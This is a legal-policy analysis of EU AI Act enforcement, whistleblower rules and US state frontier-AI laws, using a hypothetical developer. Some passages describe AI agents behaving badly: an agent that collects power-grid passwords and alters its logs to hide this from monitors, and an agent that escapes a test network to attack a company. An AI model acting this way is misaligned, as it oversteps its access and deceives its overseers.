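### Powers and fines

Marcelin notes that the Commission has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. When it requests documents under Article 91, it must specify the information and set a deadline. The AI Office may then evaluate the model under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk, but it must first consult a board of member states' representatives.

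The Commission can next request changes under *Article 93*. It can tell a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the EU representatives of foreign companies, but the clause oddly omits Article 55, which contains the duties to mitigate risks and report incidents. To demand mitigation, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". On paper, the condition is looser for the stronger measure of asking a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which need only be "necessary and appropriate".

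A developer can avoid such a request by offering commitments, which the Commission may then make binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their conduct.

*Article 101* caps fines at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million cap applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. Christoph also gives a lower limit of 1 percent for companies that refuse information or access, but the text in force since the Omnibus sets the same limit for every ground for a fine.

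The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the breach was intentional or negligent. It must first present its preliminary findings and hear the company. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A finding that Tolland's late report was negligent would again depend on what the staff knew on 11 June. The AI Office runs a separate channel for insiders with this kind of evidence.

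Signing the code has some practical advantages. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. According to Christoph, the Commission also promises in its guidelines to place more trust in signatories, while developers that don't sign can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in greater detail.

### The AI Office's staff

In their July 2025 statement, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the Act's implementation as a whole. They praised the existing staff but said there were too few of them, that they were always working to urgent deadlines, and that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. In May 2026 Christoph still described the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and cited a report by the think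 tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The AI Office has a considerable workload even if few companies fall under the rules. Signatories have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, so ten developers with one leading model each would send about twenty long technical reports a year. New models, incidents and developers that choose their own way to comply would add to that work. The Omnibus, as the Commission proposed it, would also make the office responsible for products that developers build on their own models and for AI systems inside very large online platforms.

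Money is part of the difficulty. The drafting experts pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce but has hired specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It approached candidates directly, hired them quickly and paid them far more than usual government salaries. The experts expected such specialists to go to institutes like this one if the Commission kept its usual recruitment rules.

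Because the office has a small staff, it depends more on what developers choose to tell it. The European Commission prefers informal compliance dialogues, which save effort, but officials in them see mainly what the company presents. Christoph suggests that the office instead ask every signatory early on to demonstrate how it keeps its commitments, which would reveal gaps before they become accepted practice. The Commission did move fast under the Digital Services Act, opening proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect for large platforms in 2023, but it had a larger and more experienced team for that work.

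### Research before a model reaches the market

Article 2 of the AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. A separate clause exempts models that serve only scientific research. According to one of the Act's recitals, lawmakers wanted to respect the freedom of science and support innovation. The recital also extends the exemption to research aimed at a product, so commercial developers benefit as much as universities do.

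The exemption does not fit neatly with the duties. A developer may have to notify the Commission months before release, and Article 55 expressly mentions risks that stem from development. Under the code, signatories should assess and mitigate risks throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market. The texts are easiest to reconcile if early work becomes relevant once the developer decides to sell the model. On that reading, Tolland must account for its March test in the report due on 1 April. If it cancelled the release and kept the model for research, it would have a strong argument that it owed the AI Office no explanation of the test.

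Many developers also use unreleased models in their own work, for example to write code. Recital 97 of the Act gives guidance on when a model counts as being on the market, a question that the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also addresses. Under the recital, a developer is exempt from the model duties if the use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. The recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. That would cover the most capable internal models, but a recital is not binding on its own, and the binding definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

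The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulated environment. A developer that runs an unreleased agent on real customers' accounts is clearly testing in real-world conditions. The exemption's reach is much less clear if the developer tests an agent in a simulated network and the agent escapes and attacks a real company, a scenario that the agent incidents of 2026 made more than hypothetical. The developer could argue that the exemption still applies because it never intended a real-world test.

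## How insiders can report breaches of the EU AI Act

An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), complains that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. If a declaration leaves something out, the developer's staff are the people most likely to know. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act.

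The protection comes from an older law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive. It sets minimum standards that each member state had to write into its own law by December 2021.

### The Whistleblower Directive

The directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, trainees, job applicants, former staff, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. If Tolland hired a tester through an outside firm and cancelled the contract because the tester made an accurate report, the tester would have a remedy, because the directive treats early termination of a contract as a form of retaliation.

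A person qualifies for protection if, when reporting, they had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information was true and fell within the directive's scope, even if they turn out to be wrong. A breach can be an unlawful act or omission, or conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule while respecting its wording. Protection also covers reports of reasonable suspicions and of attempts to conceal a breach. Anyone who knowingly reports something false can face penalties.

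Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel, and member states must designate authorities to receive external reports. Companies and authorities have seven days to acknowledge a report and normally three months to give feedback, though an authority can take six months in justified cases. Staff may go straight to the authority, but member states must encourage them to try the internal channel first where it would work and carries no risk of retaliation.

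The conditions for going public are stricter. A person usually has to report to an authority first and wait until the time limit passes without appropriate action. An internal report alone is not enough. They can go public without reporting to an authority if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. They can also do so if reporting to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

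Employers may not dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or otherwise punish a person for making a protected report. Such a ban would be hard to enforce if employees had to prove their managers' motives, so the directive reverses the burden of proof. The employee has to show only that they made a report and then suffered a detriment. The court then presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds" for its action.

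Confidentiality agreements do not block a protected report if the person reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. An employment contract cannot waive these rights either. But the directive does not excuse a separate crime committed to get the information, such as breaking into a colleague's account.

### Article 87 and the year without clear protection

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, extends the directive to breaches of the Act.

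The duties on developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, a year before this protection did. During that year, an employee who reported a skipped evaluation could not be sure of any protection against retaliation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, argued in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the directive already applied because the AI Act is a product safety law and the directive covers product safety.

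The Commission agreed only in part. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that it accepted that some reports about product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security might already qualify, but said protection would not automatically apply to breaches of the AI Act. The Commission probably had the better reading. The directive covers product safety breaches under the laws listed in its annex, and lawmakers would hardly have needed Article 87 if it had already covered the AI Act.

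### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

In a July 2025 statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter listed whistleblower protection among the legal gaps around the Act. They asked the AI Office to open its own channel that would allow anonymous communication and give the same rights as national channels. The office opened one on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). AIWI, which gave limited advice on the channel's policies, calls it the world's first whistleblowing channel dedicated to AI.

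The tool is for people with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models or to a provider of AI systems that the office supervises. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. Each report has a secure inbox where the office can ask questions and the person can answer anonymously. AIWI adds that three designated staff members receive all reports and need the person's consent to pass identifying details to third parties.

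The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case. It should give feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The office also runs a complaints tool for the general public, so an insider could easily pick the wrong form. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, notes that complaints made through that tool are not anonymous.

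People can report internal practices that may breach the Act, and also "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". The directive covers a narrower range of reports, so someone can send the office information it has asked for and still have no legal protection.

The Commission's page on the tool gives no figures on its use. The directive requires member states to send the Commission yearly statistics on reports to their own authorities, if these are available centrally, but it has no similar rule for an EU office. Publishing a yearly total probably wouldn't expose anyone and would help show whether insiders trust the channel.

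It is also too early to know how well the office follows up. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that about 40 staff work on AI safety, and they have many other duties. The office has at least begun to use its formal powers, sending its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

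### What signatories of the code promise their staff

Companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to promote a "healthy risk culture". CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that this includes letting staff challenge decisions about risk. The code also mentions telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

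These commitments leave companies some leeway. The wording quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) lists the yearly notice and publication of the policy among several "examples" of a healthy risk culture. A company that skipped the notice could argue that it promotes a healthy culture in other ways.

Survey answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) show that in late 2025 OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy, but Anthropic and xAI, which also signed the safety chapter, had not published theirs. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the unpublished policies mentioned the AI Office to staff.

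Unlike the directive, the promise not to retaliate covers information about systemic risks even if it does not involve a breach of law. But the company makes this promise in a voluntary code overseen by the AI Office, and a dismissed employee would probably struggle to enforce it in court. The code does not change the company's duties under the directive.

### One missing test, two employees

Suppose Tolland has signed the code, but its model report leaves out the 3 March test in which the model wrote an attack on water utilities. Two employees discover the omission in October 2026. Niamh works in Dublin on an Irish contract, and Marcus works in San Francisco on a Californian one.

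They might first wonder whether Tolland has broken the law. The omission departs from the code, but it also suggests a breach of the Act's duties on documentation and systemic risk (Articles 53 and 55). Niamh does not have to prove this, since reasonable grounds are enough.

Niamh can use Tolland's internal channel, an Irish authority or the AI Office's tool. Under the directive, a report to an EU office qualifies for protection on the same conditions as a report to a national authority. But in a guide on the EU AI Act website, Santeri Koivula of the Future of Life Institute and Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, expected reports through national authorities to receive the strongest protection. When they wrote it, Ireland had not yet designated a regulator to receive disclosures about AI. Niamh could still go to the country's Protected Disclosures Commissioner, who accepts external reports.

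Her report should give the test's date, its title and a summary of the result, so that the AI Office could ask Tolland for the test by name. The attack code is probably not necessary to reveal the omission, so she could lose her protection against confidentiality claims if she sent it.

If Tolland dismisses her in December, she only needs to show the court her report and her dismissal letter. Tolland must then prove it had another good reason, such as a redundancy plan it drew up before October. If the AI Office takes no appropriate action within the time limit, she may also tell a journalist that the test is missing from the report.

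Marcus can use the same tool, with the same confidentiality and reply deadlines, but AIWI makes clear that he gets no EU protection against retaliation. If Tolland fires him, he cannot rely on the reversed burden of proof, and the directive does not release him from his confidentiality agreement. California protects some reports made within a company or to American authorities, but its AI law does not name the AI Office as a recipient. AIWI suggests that he might get protection through the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if Tolland's omission also materially misled its shareholders. That requires a separate procedure, and AIWI advises people in his position to see a lawyer before reporting anything.

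Marcus therefore depends heavily on staying anonymous, and the investigation could expose him. If only six people know about the test and the AI Office requests it by name, Tolland could infer that one of them has probably talked. The AI Office could instead request every cyberattack test from March, which would give Tolland less of a clue but create more work for the officials.

It is less clear whether Marcus would be protected if Tolland moved him to Dublin on his Californian contract. According to Koivula and Koch's guide, he would be, because he would work in the EU. AIWI's announcement limits protection to people whose contracts are governed by EU law. The guide's view fits the directive better, because employers are forbidden to remove the directive's protections by agreement. Under AIWI's reading, a company could avoid the law by giving its European staff foreign contracts.

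### Gaps in the protection

Marcus's situation is common. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are headquartered in California, and Google DeepMind is based in London, so many of the people who test their models work outside the EU, beyond the directive's reach. AIWI defends the decision to accept their reports by citing the SEC, which gave 20 percent of its whistleblower rewards in 2021 to people outside the United States. Unlike the SEC, however, the AI Office does not pay for useful information, so an American has less reason to risk reporting to it.

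The Commission responded to the temporary gap in protection before August 2026 by emphasising the tool's encryption, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. But for staff on American contracts in the United States, confidentiality is still the only protection the EU offers.

A company may also create dangers without breaking any rule. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how American laws failed to help AI company staff in 2024 because the risks the staff feared were not yet illegal. The EU has partly solved this by legally requiring companies to mitigate systemic risks, so an employee who sees a company ignore a grave danger can usually cite Article 55.

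Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the directive would cover a report about risks that arise only from a developer's internal use of a model. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers the attacks that AI agents carried out on other companies in the summer of 2026. An employee need not be right that the Act applies, but would need reasonable grounds for thinking so.

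Judgements about testing raise a similar difficulty. Developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) observes that nothing compels developers to disclose these choices as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. If Tolland had set an easy pass mark, Niamh might think the release reckless but find it hard to name the rule it broke. Her best argument would be that the pass mark defeated the purpose of the duty to evaluate the model.

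Protection also varies between countries. Every member state had adopted a whistleblower law by July 2025, but the Commission had not yet confirmed that these laws met the directive's standards. In its 2024 report, the Commission largely agreed with the critics, finding that several countries needed to improve the range of breaches their laws covered and the protection they gave against retaliation. Countries also differ on when a person may go public and on whether authorities must accept anonymous reports. Koivula and Koch warned that some countries might be slow to add the AI Act to their national rules. A colleague of Niamh's in another member state could make the same report and have a weaker case in court.

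## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature first passed a bill to make AI developers legally responsible for preventing disasters, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a law that instead requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, follow them and report grave incidents to the state. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that follow California's closely.

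### SB 1047 and its duty of reasonable care

State senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The bill's text, archived by AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or "materially enabling" a critical harm. A critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for example from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained, and required them to hire an auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

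SB 1047 would have mattered to Tolland, whose model wrote an attack on water utilities in the test of 3 March, because the bill covered models that give "precise instructions" for such an attack as well as models that carry one out. If Tolland had released the model on 1 April as planned, California's attorney general could have asked a court to decide whether the release was reasonable. The penalty for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation, or 30 percent for a later violation. If that computation cost $200 million, the limits would have been $20 million and $60 million.

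*Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that reasonable care is the ordinary common-law standard. This standard does not require a company to prevent every harm. Courts would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with competitors' protocols, but none of these would have settled the matter alone.

Wiener argued for the bill by saying that governments tend to wait for a technology to do harm and only then regret it. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

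The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications, and that it would make developers liable for failing to foresee and block other people's misuse. Some of its other complaints were valid at first but soon became outdated as the bill changed. An early draft exempted developers from most duties if they certified, before training a model, that it would be harmless, which nobody could do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed that exemption in 2024. The committee's version still required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, but the final bill replaced this requirement with a signed statement.

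Fine-tuning was a harder problem. Under the version before the committee, the original developer stayed responsible for a model until someone else had retrained it with about a third of the computation set as the bill's threshold. The committee's staff doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much retraining. OpenAI's models begin to change their behaviour after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth of the 13 trillion that leaked figures give for GPT-4's original training. A stranger could therefore strip the safeguards from an open-weight model with very little training, and for some of these models the only reasonable care might have been not to release them. Supporters could fairly answer that nobody should release the weights of a model capable of causing mass casualties.

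### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) criticised the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Yet he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that the state might have to act alone.

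These objections are in tension, since one is that the bill covered too few models and the other is that it covered too many uses. Newsom's demand for rules grounded in "empirical evidence and science" explains the law he signed a year later better than either objection does, because a state that wants evidence before it sets standards has good reason to make companies disclose what they know. The law addresses neither objection. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, reserves most of its duties for companies with high revenue, and takes no more account than SB 1047 did of where a system is used.

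### From preventing harm to keeping promises

After the veto, Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and Wiener drew on it for a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) still mentions "due care", but only in its opening findings, which say that safety will partly depend on it. The law requires developers to describe how they handle catastrophic risk and then do what they have described, but it creates no enforceable duty of care. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls this a "very light-touch approach" and notes that the law sets no particular standard for what developers disclose.

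Under SB 1047, a court could have asked whether it was reasonable for Tolland to release the model after the March test. The question under SB 53 is instead whether Tolland broke its own published rules, so the release may be lawful if those rules don't cover such attacks.

Anthropic supported SB 53 for roughly this reason. In a letter reproduced by the Assembly committee, it welcomed disclosure in place of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates" and argued that without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety programmes. SB 53 makes it harder to cut back in secret, but a developer can still do so openly by changing its framework and publishing the new version with a justification within 30 days. If Tolland relaxed its rules on 20 March and released the model on 1 April, the public might not see the change until 19 April. A cautious company lawyer will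 also probably recommend vague promises, because precise ones create more legal exposure.

### Who SB 53 covers and what they must publish

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers.

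Outsiders can find it difficult to tell which developers have crossed the threshold. In January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. By July, METR was also listing Google and Anthropic among the companies covered by the state laws. Unlike EU law, SB 53 does not separately require developers to notify the state when a model passes the threshold.

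Trade associations criticized the revenue test, citing DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build a powerful model. They also quoted the governor's experts, who had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. They are right that a small company's model can be dangerous, but the revenue test spares start-ups the cost of compliance. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, though only the legislature can adopt them.

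Each large developer has to publish a safety framework. Among other things, it must explain:

- how the company decides that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does about them
- how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- how it uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased models from theft
- how it manages the risk that a model in internal use gets around the company's oversight.

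Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Companies may black out trade secrets and security details if they explain why, but they must keep the full text for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

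Developers' duties under California's law depend on its definition of catastrophic risk. The Legislature defined it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The harm must also come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. LawAI observes that a cyberattack that a person directs falls outside the definition, however large it is. The test of 3 March showed that Tolland's model could write an attack for someone else to use, so Tolland could argue that its release report need not mention the test.

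### Internal use, incidents and penalties

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer tells the office it will follow another reasonable schedule. This part of SB 53 applies to models that the company may never sell, which the EU's rules do not clearly cover. The Assembly committee explained that the most serious risks may emerge well before release. Industry groups replied that quarterly reports were unnecessary and that hackers or foreign governments might steal them from the state. The law keeps the summaries out of public records and restricts which officials can read them, but the state must still secure its own computers.

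All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
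- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category covers events that have not yet hurt anyone. Unless it falls in that category, the theft of a model's weights is not a critical safety incident until somebody is injured, whereas signatories of the EU's code must report it within five days. The attack that wrecked the pumps in the earlier example would not qualify either, because a criminal directed it and the damage to one utility was far below $1 billion. Tolland would not have had to report it in California, though it might have had two days to do so in the EU.

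A large developer that breaks its own framework, misses a report or makes a forbidden statement faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it. Trade associations called this excessive for what might be a paperwork error and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a breach. But for the smallest company in the large tier, the maximum penalty is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue, compared with 3 percent in the EU. An earlier draft of SB 53 had allowed $10 million. Developers with less revenue also have to report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

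Incident reports are confidential, so the public has few ways to check whether companies comply. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly figures with the companies' names removed.

### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a weaker version. OpenAI and the super PAC Leading the Future had lobbied her to align the act with California's SB 53, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the 2025 version and repeats California's sentence about due care. Its penalties are similar to California's, according to METR.

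The main remaining difference is that New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, rather than California's 15 days. In December 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) described the 72 hours as starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The final law also includes a "reasonable belief" test. New York will also require more detailed frameworks, and a new office in its Department of Financial Services can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

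Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California had dropped the same idea from SB 53 in the last weeks of negotiation. The Illinois law also sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. It takes effect on the same day as New York's, but its framework and audit rules do not apply until January 2028.

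The auditor must understand frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on what it finds. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, but can require the auditor to read sensitive files on the developer's premises. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

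A model may be unsafe even if its developer gets a perfect audit result. METR reads the law as requiring an audit of procedure, because the auditor must compare the company's conduct with its framework and the reporting rules but does not have to judge the model itself. Suppose Tolland's framework requires four cyberattack tests and a delay in release only if a model can shut down a national power grid unaided. The auditor confirms that Tolland ran all four tests, that the model fell below the limit and that the summary was accurate. The model may still be able to shut down a city's grid, or a fifth test might have revealed a more dangerous ability.

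The audit is still worth having because, under SB 53 alone, nobody outside the company routinely checks whether it ran the four tests. An auditor who asks for the records can find that a test is missing, but only if the company hands over enough of them to show it.

### One incident, three deadlines

Suppose in May 2027 Tolland uses an unreleased agent to maintain its servers. The agent collects passwords for a regional power grid and alters its activity logs, which hides this from Tolland's monitors. Nobody had set up a test to provoke such behaviour. An engineer notices a gap in the logs on 4 May. By 6 p.m. on 6 May, she knows what the agent did and tells her manager that an attack on the grid could have cost billions. At noon on 14 May, a committee classes the event as a critical safety incident.

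| State | Due if the clock starts on 6 May | Due if it starts on 14 May | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 21 May | 29 May | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | 9 May, 6 p.m. | 17 May, noon | Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | 9 May, 6 p.m. | 17 May, noon | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |

The table assumes that Illinois's reporting period starts at the same time as New York's. In New York the engineer's message is strong evidence of a reasonable belief, so Tolland should report by 9 May. California's period runs from "discovering" the incident, which the law does not define, so Tolland has more room to argue that discovery happened on 14 May. That argument may not be worth making, because once Tolland has written a report for New York, it gains little by waiting nearly three more weeks to report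 to California.

If the staff find at 8 a.m. on 7 May that the agent still has access to the grid and could cut off power to several hospitals within hours, all three laws require Tolland to alert an appropriate authority by 8 a.m. on 8 May. Tolland must still file the ordinary reports afterwards.

### Whom SB 53 protects

The engineer's colleagues are the people most likely to know about her message, and SB 53 newly protects some of them. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against these "covered employees" for reporting that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe this, but the report is protected even if the company has broken no law.

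The permitted recipients are the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, and another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or the public. It also omits the Office of Emergency Services for reports of a danger that breaks no law, which is odd because that office receives the companies' own incident reports.

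Large developers must also run an internal channel that covered employees can use to report anonymously. The company must send the employee monthly updates and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses. LawAI values this route to the board but warns that companies could often work out who wrote a report, especially if few people may use the channel, and that the law does not expressly forbid them to try. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they need reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. An employee with an honest but poorly founded worry could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under this clause if the company identified and punished them.

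Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code gives much wider protection, covering any employee who reports a violation of law to a government agency or to a suitable person in the company. It now also covers reports of many kinds of broken safety promises, because SB 53 makes them violations of law.

Suppose three people work on Tolland's models in San Francisco. Marcus tests them for dangerous capabilities, Elena sells them, and Tom tests them for an outside firm. If Tolland skips an evaluation that its framework promises, Marcus and Elena are both protected if they report the breach to the attorney general. If Tolland complies with a weak framework but prepares to release a model that could attack power grids on its own, Marcus is protected if he reports the danger, but Elena probably is not. Tom has no protection in either case, unless a court treats him as Tolland's employee.

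If Tolland fires Marcus, Marcus must show that his report was a contributing factor in the firing. Tolland must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired him anyway. A judge can order temporary relief, which stays in force during an appeal, and can make Tolland pay Marcus's legal fees if Marcus wins.

### The dispute over the narrow clause

LawAI's strongest criticism is of the threshold. Under SB 53's wording, an employee who foresees 49 deaths has nothing to report unless the company has also broken a law. Hundreds of deaths in separate accidents might not count either, because they would not arise from a single incident. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers a significant danger to even one person. The threshold also requires employees to make estimates that nobody can make well. A tester may know that a model helps with a pathogen but not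 whether the result would be five deaths or five thousand.

The definition of a covered employee is also uncertain. LawAI thinks it probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety. It might include information security staff, since under the whistleblower clause the theft of a model is an incident if it leads to any loss of property. A court could instead limit the definition to a small team that works on catastrophic risk, and employees have to decide whether to speak before any court has ruled.

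In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Princeton researcher Luskin (2025) fears that these qualifications will make lawsuits long and expensive. Luskin also finds it unclear whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, and whether a member of Congress is a federal authority. The doubt about the attorney general is less serious than it looks, because SB 53 refers employees to the hotline that California's attorney general runs, and the federal attorney general is a federal authority in any case. The doubt about Congress is real, and LawAI shares it.

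Luskin notes that SB 53 does not specify back pay or damages as remedies, whereas LawAI expects a whistleblower who sues to be entitled to damages. Both could be right, because SB 53 adds to the remedies in other laws. The state's own fine for retaliation is only $10,000, which is small for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue.

The San Francisco Public Press reported that early drafts of the whistleblower clause covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, but that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 removed those groups. When the newspaper asked Senator Wiener to explain the late changes, he could not recall the details. The newspaper compared the final clause with federal aviation, car and railway laws, which protect contractors and employees who report hazards even when no law has been broken.

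That comparison is damaging, but the outlet overstates it by saying SB 53 protects employees only after harm has occurred. The whistleblower clause covers a danger that the company's activities "pose", and a catastrophic risk is by definition something that may happen later. The mistake seems to come from the law's list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual injury. The clause uses that list only to help define which jobs make someone a covered employee, and the list does not limit what those employees can report.

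Others argue for drafting the protections narrowly. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people qualified for protection, more of them might misuse it. Gandhi also took seriously developers' wish to protect trade secrets. Trade associations argued that the law needs a clear rule because researchers often disagree about what is risky. They also said that existing law already protects people who report illegal acts.

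SB 53 protects only reports to managers, colleagues and the authorities, and the reports are exempt from public records requests, so protecting more employees would add rather little risk of leaking trade secrets. The trade secrets argument would be strong if the law also protected disclosures to the press. It is reasonable to want a bright line, but a forecast of more than 50 casualties is not one. A rule that protected any employee who reported a serious danger to the attorney general would be simpler to apply, though the attorney general would probably receive more weak reports, and someone with technical knowledge would have to sort them.

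Even a good report may not lead to action. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger when no law has been broken, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change what it is doing. SB 53 does not require a company to tell that office when it sees a specific and substantial danger, so the warning depends on an employee willing to take the risk of reporting.

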